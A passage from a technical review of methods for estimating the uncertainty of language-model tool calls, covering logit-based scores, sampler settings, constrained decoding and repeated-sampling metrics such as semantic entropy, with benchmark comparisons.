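The scores so far all use probabilities, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that the softmax step that produces them discards useful information. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, as do logits of 30 and 28. They interpret the level of the logits as how much evidence the model received in training. On this view, a low probability can mean that the model has strong evidence for several good answers. For example, when Llama 2 was asked to name a president, its most probable name had a probability of only 0.377. Similarly, a high probability can mean that the model's training supplied only one answer, right or wrong.

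Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits α₁ … α_K, with sum α₀, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It computes two uncertainties:

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the logits are low overall, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the evidence is spread over several tokens. ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. EU is 0.050 for logits of 20 and 18 and 0.033 for logits of 30 and 28, even though both pairs give the same probabilities. The method treats a token as unreliable if the product of AU and EU is high, and it scores an answer by averaging over its least reliable tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,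 the method achieved AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 with six Llama models, 0.02 to 0.08 higher than token entropy.

This may not carry over to tool calls. Ma and colleagues did not test any, and their main objection to probabilities is weaker for tool calls because a recipient or an amount usually has one right value. AU also depends on the ratio of the logits, while softmax depends on their difference. Logits of 20 and 18 therefore produce an AU of 0.68, close to the 0.69 of an even split, although the model would choose the leading token 88% of the time.

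The theoretical argument also has a gap. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. They argue that training still controls the level of the logits, because the loss can be split into a part that fits the data and a part that restrains the logits. But when all logits rise together, the changes in the two parts cancel exactly, so the loss exerts no direct pressure on their common level. If that level does track knowledge, something else in training must explain why. LogTokU also needs the raw logits, which cannot be recovered from logged probabilities.

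### Temperature and truncation in the log

Two logs of the same call can contain different probabilities, because the sampler modifies the logits before drawing a token. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the usual order, in which the sampler applies the temperature, keeps the k most probable tokens (top-k), and then keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). After each cut, it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

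The recommended settings for the Qwen3 models in thinking mode are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. In the example of the three Marias, the temperature raises the probability of Lopez from 0.844 to 0.959. That exceeds 0.95, so top-p removes Rossi and Klein and leaves Lopez with a probability of 1. The NLL and entropy logged at this stage would both be 0, which would hide the uncertainty in the model's original distribution.

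Whether the returned log-probabilities reflect sampling settings such as temperature depends on the software. According to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on the forum of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, the current version of vLLM computes log-probabilities from the raw logits by default, before applying temperature, top-k or top-p. It also has a "processed" mode that returns the values after all these steps, which some reinforcement-learning software needs. Anyone who compares scores between systems has to know which mode each one used.

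Changing the temperature can even change which of two calls looks riskier. Suppose one call has a single doubtful token, whose only alternative is 1 logit behind, and another has three doubtful tokens, each with one alternative 2 logits behind. At a temperature of 1, their G-NLLs are 0.31 and 0.38, so the call with three doubtful tokens is more uncertain. At 0.5, they are 0.13 and 0.05, so the order reverses. Ye and colleagues point out more generally that rescaling logits before adding up the tokens can reorder calls of different lengths.

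A smaller problem is that the log includes only the top K tokens, so if another tool's name begins with a token outside the top K, its probability is missing. vLLM's *sampling params* documentation lists a setting, `logprob_token_ids`, that accepts up to 128 chosen tokens. These could include the tokens where the available tool names first differ.

### Forcing the call to fit a schema

Many applications use constrained decoding to make every call conform to the tool's description, as OpenAI's strict mode does. At each position the software masks all tokens that would make the call invalid and rescales the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) writes the new probability of a valid token v as

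q(v) = p(v) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to valid tokens. The mask therefore lowers the NLL of the written token by −ln Z. If nearly all the probability was already on valid tokens, Z is close to 1 and little changes. If only one token is valid, its probability becomes 1 whatever the model preferred.

Logging probabilities after masking out invalid tokens can hide the errors that a score should catch. Suppose the customer asks to pay Maria Berg, but the tool accepts only saved contacts, and the only saved Maria is Maria Lopez. After `Maria`, the model gives Berg a probability of 0.9 and Lopez 0.1. The mask removes Berg, so the assistant addresses the payment to Maria Lopez with a logged probability of 1. The NLL of the surname is then 0, compared with 2.30 under the unmasked probabilities.

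The opening token of a call is vulnerable in the same way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that when a model would naturally answer in ordinary sentences, the opening brace of a JSON object can have a very low probability. In its small example, valid tokens never had more than 53% of the probability and had almost none at the start. If an application forces a call in reply to a question about mortgage rates, the log won't show that the model was unlikely to call any tool.

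The distortion extends to comparisons between whole calls. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives how constraints change the relative probability of two valid texts s and s′:

P_con(s) / P_con(s′) = [P(s) / P(s′)] · [Π Z(s′) / Π Z(s)]

Each product multiplies the token probabilities at all positions in that text, so a call that needed a lot of masking rises in probability relative to one that needed little. In tests on recommending software services, *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constraints consistently lowered token entropy.

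These problems are not a reason to avoid constraints. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that constraints generally improve answers when the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same. Developers can enforce the schema but score the unmasked probabilities, as Cook and Song did by applying softmax to the whole vocabulary before masking. Logging Z as well would be useful, since a low Z shows that the model gave most of its probability to tokens the schema forbids. Developers should also test where the serving software applies its mask, because a log taken before temperature is not necessarily taken before masking. They can do this by forcing a position where only one unlikely token is valid and checking whether its logged probability is 1, which would mean the log was taken after masking.

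### Reasoning before the call

Many models write out their reasoning before the call. If that text ends with "so the recipient is Maria Lopez", the model only has to copy the name, and its tokens will have probabilities near 1 however uncertain the choice was. With x for the request, r for the reasoning and a for the call, the probability of the call is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The log contains only p(a | x, r) for the reasoning r that the model wrote. Suppose the model's reasoning would settle on Lopez 60% of the time and Rossi 40% of the time, and the model would then copy the chosen surname with probability 0.99. The surname's NLL is 0.01 in both cases. Averaged over all the reasoning the model might produce, the probability of Lopez is about 0.60, which gives an NLL of 0.51.

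Reasoning affects a model's choice more in some cases than in others. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted three Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. When choosing one tool from a list, the models almost never changed their choice while reasoning. Across all tasks, however, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of cases. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify a model's decision about calling a tool from its internal activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering those activations flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

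Models do not always decide early. On the synthetic puzzles in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a similar classifier applied at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than chance. Those puzzles required several steps of deduction, however, and picking a tool from a short list usually does not. A model can also become more certain of an early pick as it reasons, and counting changes of answer, as Datta and colleagues did, would not reveal that.

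The arguments of a call often remain undecided after the tool has been chosen. Kang and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and had the model write the first tool call 16 times. A second model sorted the calls by purpose and found 2.9 to 3.4 kinds on average, although for about 30% of the pieces of reasoning all 16 calls were of one kind. Their tools took Python code, search queries and regions of an image, which can vary much more than the name of a payee. Token probabilities after reasoning are therefore likely to be more informative for a search query than for a bank transfer.

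Scoring the reasoning along with the call doesn't solve the problem, because a model can express the same thought in many ways, and the sum would mostly measure uncertainty about wording. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the action tokens. Recovering the uncertainty hidden by the reasoning requires having the model reason from scratch several times and comparing the resulting calls.

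## Computing uncertainty from repeated samples

With repeated sampling, the developer has the model write the tool call several times from the same context and measures how much the versions differ.

### Drawing the samples

The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the context fixed, so that every sample starts from the same conversation, tool descriptions and earlier tool results.
2. Draw J replies at a temperature above 0, and execute none of the calls in them. A model that reasons before calling a tool has to reason from scratch each time.
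3. Parse each reply into tool names and arguments.
4. Put equivalent replies into the same group.
5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

The application then runs at most one call. Ye and colleagues scored the greedy call this way, using ten samples at a temperature of 1. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled entire runs instead of single calls.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a method for question answering that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that doesn't need token probabilities.

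The sampler's settings can remove the variation the method relies on. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, compared repeated tool calls from three small models. One of these, Phi-4-mini, uses greedy decoding by default, so they gave it Llama's default settings, a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. With those settings, every sample in the example of the three Marias would still be Lopez. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which would keep Rossi and remove only Klein.

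Dropping replies that don't parse makes the model look more certain than it is. If seven of ten replies agree and the other three don't parse, the agreement is 70% when all ten are counted and 100% when the three are dropped. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested agreement scores on maths problems and in a simulated house, and counted an unparseable answer as support for no candidate. A reply that asks a question, such as "Which Maria?", should have its own group because it is a reasonable alternative to calling a tool.

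Sethi also produced variation by rewording the prompt three times and decoding greedily. This measures sensitivity to wording, and it works only if the rewording leaves the task unchanged. One of Sethi's two versions deleted recent history, which in a banking conversation might include the surname.

### From groups to a score

Suppose the banking assistant writes the transfer to Maria ten times:

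| Samples | Call |
|---|---|
| 4 | `send_money(recipient="Maria Lopez", amount=40, currency="EUR")` |
| 3 | `send_money(amount=40, recipient="Maria Lopez", currency="EUR")` |
| 2 | `send_money(recipient="Maria Rossi", amount=40, currency="EUR")` |
| 1 | `request_money(recipient="Maria Lopez", amount=40, currency="EUR")` |

The first two rows differ only in the order of the arguments, so they belong together, and the groups have 7, 2 and 1 members. Self-consistency (SC) is the share of samples in the largest group. Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) measures how widely the samples spread over all the groups. With nₖ samples in group k:

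SC = maxₖ nₖ / J

DSE = −Σₖ (nₖ / J) ln(nₖ / J)

Here self-consistency is 0.7, and the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. Self-consistency would be 1 and entropy 0 if all ten calls were identical, and 0.1 and 2.30 nats if all ten were different.

Self-consistency ignores how the minority samples split, so it can rank the uncertainty of two requests differently from discrete entropy. A 6–4 split has a self-consistency of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67. A 7–1–1–1 split is less uncertain by self-consistency (0.7) but more uncertain by entropy (0.94). The choice made little difference in Ye and colleagues' tests, where the average AUROC of self-consistency was equal to that of discrete entropy or at most 0.01 lower.

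Which call the application will run matters more, because the greedy call isn't always the most common one. If the greedy call named Rossi, a self-consistency of 0.7 would describe a call that the application won't run. Sethi avoids this problem by computing the share of samples that match the proposed call, which would be 0.2 for Rossi. Running a call from the largest group would also solve it.

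With white-box access, a developer can weight each group by the probabilities of its members instead of counting them. For samples y₁ … y_J and request x:

p(cₖ) = Σ_{yⱼ in cₖ} p(yⱼ | x) / Σⱼ p(yⱼ | x)

SE = −Σₖ p(cₖ) ln p(cₖ)

This is the original form of semantic entropy (SE). For sentences, the weights add information because almost every sample has a different text. Tool calls often repeat word for word, so the result depends on how repeated texts are counted. Suppose the groups of 7, 2 and 1 samples each consisted of a single repeated text, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.05. Counting each text once gives group weights of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06 and an entropy of 0.73, close to the discrete 0.80. The formula Ye and colleagues published adds a text's probability every time the text was drawn. This counts a common call's frequency twice, through its high probability and its many copies,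 so the weights become 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues also averaged the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them, so that long answers would not get tiny weights, though they note that this has little theoretical justification. These details seem to have little effect on the ranking of calls. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the average AUROCs of the weighted and discrete versions differed by at most 0.01, so a developer without token probabilities loses very little by using the discrete version.

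### What counts as the same call

The score depends heavily on the rule for grouping. These are the results of four rules for the same ten samples:

| Grouping rule | Group sizes | Self-consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| AST matching (full call) | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Recipient only | 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Tool name only | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

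Unlike AST matching, exact matching counts a different order of arguments as disagreement. In Ye and colleagues' tests, AST matching raised the average AUROC of weighted semantic entropy on eight of ten task combinations, for example from 0.72 to 0.74 on the four answerable BFCL tasks together. The gain was statistically significant only on Parallel, where it was largest (0.66 to 0.69). This is plausible because replies with several calls can differ harmlessly in more places.

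Grouping by tool name alone makes the assistant look much more certain, because nine of the ten samples call `send_money`. The remaining 0.48 nats of the full call's entropy come from the arguments. The decision to run a call should depend on the full-call score, since a transfer to the wrong Maria is an error even when the tool is right. The narrower scores help choose the next step. In this example, the samples differ mostly in the recipient, so the assistant should ask which Maria the customer means.

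AST matching can still be too strict, for example by treating `amount=40` and `amount=40.00` as different. The parser in *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem for maths answers by treating 26 and 26.00 as equal. Rewriting equivalent values in one standard form is called canonicalisation, and it can change which answer is the most common (Mouzouni, 2026, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*). Suppose six samples contain the right amount, three in each format, and four contain the same wrong amount. The wrong amount is the most common answer unless canonicalisation combines the two groups of three.

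Rules can also be too loose. Ignoring capital letters is harmless for a currency code, but on many systems it would merge two different file paths. Whether a difference matters depends on context. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers to a question about the launch of a television service gave the full date and others only the year. Their method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. The difference probably didn't matter to the person asking, but it could matter to a tool that searches by date.

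Farquhar and colleagues grouped sentences by textual entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. This works well for sentences. Semantic entropy, which is computed over these groups, had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that didn't group answers by meaning.

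Semantic entropy computed with an entailment model worked badly for tool calls. Ye and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model, to judge entailment between calls that Qwen2.5-7B had written for the four answerable tasks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact text matching. This was a single test with one model writing the calls and one judging them, so a stronger judge might do better. But there is good reason to expect trouble, because a call is an instruction and can't be true or false. Two calls are equivalent when they pass the same arguments to the same tool, which a parser can check directly. An entailment model infers equivalence from the wording, which is almost the same for calls with `amount=40` and `amount=400`.

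Checking entailment is also slow. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples, and that the entailment model's mistakes carry over into the groups. Ten samples could require comparing up to 45 pairs, each in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this by comparing a new answer with only one member of each existing group. In Ye and colleagues' test, the entailment checks added hours of processing. Comparing meanings still makes sense for some arguments, such as the text of an email, so a developer could compare meanings for those alone and match the rest exactly.

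Broecker and colleagues compared repeated calls without grouping them. They turned each call into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measured how far apart the embeddings were. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to filter out uncertain calls. Their score was the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, with filtered calls counting as neither. When the filter used only the text returned by Llama-3.2-3B, it raised this score from 0.320 to 0.465 on Parallel-Multiple but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.685 on Simple. They labelled a set of repeated calls as correct only if every call in it was correct, so their results measure how well the filter finds sets that contain any error, not how well it scores the one call that an application is about to run.

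### What a small sample can miss

Ten samples are unlikely to reveal a rare alternative. If the model names Rossi 5% of the time, the chance that none of the ten samples names Rossi is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Unanimous samples are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Let q be the probability that a new sample would disagree with the ten. After ten matching samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on q solves (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.26, so the model might still write something else about a quarter of the time. The table gives the same two figures for other sample sizes.

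| Samples | Chance of missing a 5% alternative | Highest disagreement rate compatible with unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 30 | 21% | 10% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% |

Ruling out a disagreement rate above 5% takes 59 unanimous samples. Mouzouni reports a similar number for the related problem of identifying the most common answer. A rule that keeps sampling until it reaches 95% confidence cannot stop before the 53rd sample, which is more than most applications would draw.

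Missing groups also bias the entropy downwards. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this on question answering by comparing small samples with a reference value from 100 samples. One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It first estimates the coverage C, the share of the model's probability that belongs to groups already in the sample:

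C = 1 − f₁ / J

Here f₁ is the number of groups with a single member. The Chao–Shen estimator then scales down each group's share p̂ₖ = nₖ / J, and gives more weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σₖ C p̂ₖ ln(C p̂ₖ) / [1 − (1 − C p̂ₖ)ᴶ]

For the 7–2–1 split, one group has a single member, so C is 0.9 and the correction raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and colleagues developed a variant that estimates coverage differently. With ten samples, this variant had a lower average squared error than the uncorrected entropy for all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a newer estimator and reports better accuracy than existing ones on small samples from 72 test distributions.

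These corrections have no effect when all the samples of a tool call agree. No group then has only one member, so C is 1 and the corrected entropy is still 0, whether the call had no real alternative or the sample missed one. Such agreement is common with deployed models. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) found that 94% to 96% of resampled calls from two commercial models were identical.

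Small samples also allow only a few different scores. Sethi's three rewordings could give an agreement of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Five samples can split into groups in seven ways, and ten samples in 42. Ties make it hard to set a threshold. If 70% of an assistant's calls have unanimous samples, the developer can hold back the other 30%, but holding back 40% would mean picking some of the unanimous calls at random. Arana and colleagues argue that five samples are nevertheless enough for structured answers, because the main distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. They tested this on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions, where entropy over five samples had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 with four commercial models.

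### Choosing the temperature and the number of samples

A higher temperature makes the model's alternatives appear more often. In the example of the three Marias, the chance that all ten samples name Lopez is 81% at a temperature of 0.5, 18% at 1 and 3% at 1.5.

But a higher temperature also introduces mistakes at tokens where the model strongly favors one option. If a call has 30 tokens, each with one alternative that is 6 logits behind, the model writes the expected call 93% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 58% of the time at 1.5, 23% at 2 and 2% at 3. At the higher settings, samples would disagree on almost every request, even those where the model strongly favors one call at a temperature of 1.

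Ye and colleagues measured the combined effect for weighted semantic entropy with AST matching. With ten samples at a temperature of 1, this method's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.75 on the three task sets below. They then changed one setting at a time. The figures are changes in AUROC from this baseline, averaged over eight models.

| Setting | Simple | Four answerable tasks together | All five tasks, including Irrelevance |
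|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Temperature 1.5 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | +0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Temperature 3 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 5 samples | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 20 samples | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 30 samples | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 40 samples | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The clearest result is that a temperature of 0.5 is too low. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 helped on all the answerable tasks, by 0.03 to 0.04, but hardly at all once the set included requests that no available tool could satisfy. Above 1.5, the gains shrank or turned into losses. Adding samples helped up to about 30, with no further gain at 40. On the answerable tasks, raising the temperature to 1.5 helped about as much as tripling the number of samples.

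These differences are small, and the best temperature probably depends on the model, since some models concentrate probability more sharply than others. For question answering, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a tuned temperature consistently beat fixed values such as 0.5 and 1. A developer with labelled calls could also tune the temperature, and should check the chosen value on requests not used for tuning. Without labelled calls, ten samples at a temperature of 1 are a reasonable start, and 1.5 is worth trying if nearly all the samples agree.

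Random sampling may not be the best way to find alternative calls, because most draws repeat the most probable one. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) argues for beam search, which keeps several of the most probable texts at each step and so returns distinct candidates. Beam search requires control over decoding that many commercial interfaces don't offer.

### Stable mistakes and harmless variation

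Agreement measures how stable the model's choice is, and a stable choice can be wrong. In Ye and colleagues' example about Rodin's sculptures, every sample included the unneeded argument `year=1882`, and the samples differed only in details such as the type of quotation mark. AST matching put them all into one group, giving a self-consistency of 1 and an entropy of 0, the same scores as for a call that is certainly right. Exact text matching would have shown some uncertainty, but only because of those details.

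Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. A misleading tool description could also lead a model to make the same wrong call repeatedly, since every sample starts from the same description.

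In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a question-answering error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because an error with unanimous samples can at best tie with a correct answer on entropy. The frequency of these errors is more informative. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of better models' errors. The low temperature probably inflated the count of self-consistent errors somewhat, since *HACK* (2025) found more confident wrong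 answers at 0.5 than at 1 with Mistral models.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a model that favors the wrong call. If a model writes the wrong call 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong call wins a majority vote 68% of the time with five samples and 85% of the time with 25. Mouzouni describes this as amplifying the model's bias. Self-consistency would settle near 0.6 in this example, which still indicates some uncertainty, but it would be 1 and indicate none if the model wrote the wrong call every time.

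The opposite problem, which rarely affects payments, occurs when the samples disagree but every call is acceptable. A model looking for a restaurant might search for "Italian restaurants Lisbon" in one sample and "best pasta in Lisbon" in the next, and both searches could serve the user well.

Even when disagreement indicates an error, another sample may not fix it. Sethi had Qwen2.5-3B replace a proposed answer with a new sample whenever fewer than half of the reworded prompts produced the same answer. The agreement score separated right from wrong outcomes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the replacements didn't change any outcomes. When samples disagree about a tool call, it is therefore often better to hold the call back or ask the user than to run a different sample.

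## How well each route predicts wrong single calls

Ye and colleagues compared token probabilities and repeated sampling on the same BFCL replies. The replies came from eight open Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The sampling scores used ten samples at a temperature of 1. The study tested every score against the labels of the same greedy replies, so a higher AUROC reflects a better score rather than an easier set of calls.

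### Results on the BFCL tasks

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight models. For the true/false self-check (P(True)), the prompt contains the model's greedy reply, the ten samples, and a question about whether the reply is right. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True".

| Score | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-Multiple | Four answerable tasks | Simple and Irrelevance | All five tasks |
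|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Mean NLL | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Maximum NLL | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, AST matching | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, exact text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Self-consistency, AST matching | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
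| True/false self-check | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Length | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

G-NLL has the highest AUROC in every column except Parallel, where mean NLL is 0.01 higher. On the four answerable tasks together, it ranks a random correct call as safer than a random wrong one about three times out of four. That is good enough to decide which calls to check first, but many wrong calls will still look safe. These scores reach similar AUROCs in question answering.

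Mean NLL does well on each task separately but drops to 0.71 when the four are combined, probably because it is biased towards long replies, which are more often wrong in that mixture. The self-check does worse than everything except length, even though it uses all ten samples and a token probability.

G-NLL's lead is largest when the set includes the mistaken calls from Irrelevance. Adding these calls to Simple raises G-NLL's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.81 but leaves that of AST-matched semantic entropy at 0.75. Length has an AUROC of 0.50 on the combined set, so reply length alone doesn't explain G-NLL's result there.

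### Why sampling adds little

In question answering, people usually sample because a model can phrase one answer in many ways, which makes the probability of any single text a poor guide. A model has much less freedom in a tool call, because the prompt lists the tools and their arguments and the format is fixed. Tokens in calls therefore have higher probabilities, 0.97 on average against 0.71 in question answering. Sampling still finds disagreement about many calls, but less than it finds about answers in ordinary language. Ye and colleagues found that ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average for calls and 6.4 for questions.

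The remaining uncertainty is in a few tokens. In the reply about Rodin's sculptures, for example, the model gave the unneeded `year` a probability slightly below 1, and all ten samples included it. Even a small drop in that token's probability raises G-NLL, whereas a sampling score changes only if at least one sample differs.

G-NLL can separate two calls that repeated sampling scores as tied. Suppose each call has one uncertain token, with a probability of 0.98 in the first call and 0.999 in the second, and all other tokens are certain. Their G-NLLs are 0.020 and 0.001, so G-NLL always ranks the first call as riskier. With ten samples of each call, there is an 81% chance that the samples agree completely for both calls, which gives them the same sampling score.

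The effect of the sampling settings fits this explanation. With a temperature of 1.5 or with 30 samples, AST-matched semantic entropy equals plain G-NLL on the answerable tasks or exceeds it by up to 0.02, but it still trails when the set includes Irrelevance. However, the explanation is based on averages and a worked example, and no experiment has isolated it as the cause.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a sampling check misses repeated errors. Three models each wrote 2,411 calls to tools such as calculators and loan planners, and the check compared three runs of every request. When the runs disagreed, the call was almost always wrong (precision 0.99 to 1). But the check caught only 79% of the wrong calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 73% by Llama-3.1-8B and 45% by Qwen-7B. The rest were errors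 that the model repeated. Healy and colleagues did not test token probabilities, so it is unknown how many of these errors G-NLL would have caught. In question answering, Tan and colleagues found that even classifiers trained on a model's internal states did worse on repeated errors than on others.

### What the significance tests support

G-NLL's lead is less certain than the averages make it look. Ye and colleagues calculated the difference in AUROC between two scores for each of the eight models, then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one score's AUROC was consistently higher. With eight models, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, and it occurs only when the same score has the higher AUROC on all eight. The table gives the median difference for each comparison, with the p-value in brackets.

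| Comparison | Four answerable tasks | Simple and Irrelevance | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL minus AST-matched semantic entropy | +0.021 (0.312) | +0.061 (0.008) | +0.040 (0.039) |
| Semantic entropy: AST matching minus exact text | +0.020 (0.055) | −0.004 (0.383) | +0.005 (0.312) |
| G-NLL: meaningful tokens minus all tokens | 0.000 (0.641) | +0.007 (0.250) | +0.005 (0.383) |

The median result is better for G-NLL than for semantic entropy on all ten sets of tasks in the study, but the difference is significant only on the two that include Irrelevance. Even those two results are tentative, because the ten sets overlap and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which a test on only eight models can't produce. For answerable requests, the study shows no clear advantage for sampling at the default settings, but doesn't establish that sampling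 is worse.

The evidence for scoring only the meaningful tokens, such as argument values, is also mixed. On the four answerable tasks, this raises the average AUROC of G-NLL from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change is zero, so about half the models gained nothing. Ye and colleagues state in an earlier abstract on Apple's website that selecting these tokens can improve token-probability scores, which is a stronger claim than the one in the current paper.

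AUROC also hides a case in which sampling does better on PRR@30%, a metric that depends only on the 30% of calls that a score ranks as most uncertain.

| Score, on the four answerable tasks | AUROC | PRR@30% | PRR@50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| G-NLL, meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, exact text | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, AST matching | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

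At 30%, AST-matched semantic entropy scores higher than plain G-NLL on all eight sets of answerable tasks, but lower on the two sets with Irrelevance (0.52 against 0.59, and 0.45 against 0.48). G-NLL on meaningful tokens scores best on seven of the ten sets at 30% and on all ten at 50%. The margins are small, and Ye and colleagues did not test them for significance.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that disagreement between samples is strong evidence of an error, so the calls that the sampling score ranks as most likely to be wrong are good ones to hold back. Calls whose samples all agree tie at the bottom of the ranking. These ties lower the AUROC, but they don't affect an assistant that would run all of those calls anyway.

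### What holding calls back achieves

The next table shows the gain in accuracy from using G-NLL on meaningful tokens, averaged over the eight models.

| Task | All calls run | 30% most uncertain held back | Only the 10% most certain run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | just under 92% | 96% | about 98% |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% | about 98% |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Parallel-Multiple | 79% | 86% | 93% |
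| Simple and Irrelevance | 75% | 85% | about 95% |
| All five tasks | 80% | 90% | about 95% |

To achieve these gains, the assistant also holds back many right replies. Out of 100 Parallel-Multiple replies, 21 are wrong. After the assistant holds back 30, about 10 of the 70 that run are still wrong, so the 30 held back include about 11 wrong replies and 19 right ones. On Simple, where errors are rarer, the 30 held back include about 5 wrong replies and 25 right ones.

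Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the assistant does with a call it holds back. Asking the customer to confirm 25 correct transfers to stop 5 wrong ones may be acceptable, but refusing all 30 probably isn't. Even a very strict threshold doesn't eliminate errors, since the last column shows that about 7% of the most certain Parallel-Multiple replies are wrong.

### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

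Ye and colleagues label each reply only as right or wrong, but comparing two of their tasks gives some indication of whether the type of error matters. The Simple task offers one tool, so nearly all errors are in the arguments. The Multiple task also requires choosing between tools. G-NLL scores 0.77 on Simple and 0.76 on Multiple, and AST-matched semantic entropy scores 0.75 on both. Having to choose a tool therefore makes no visible difference, but most errors on Multiple could still be wrong arguments.

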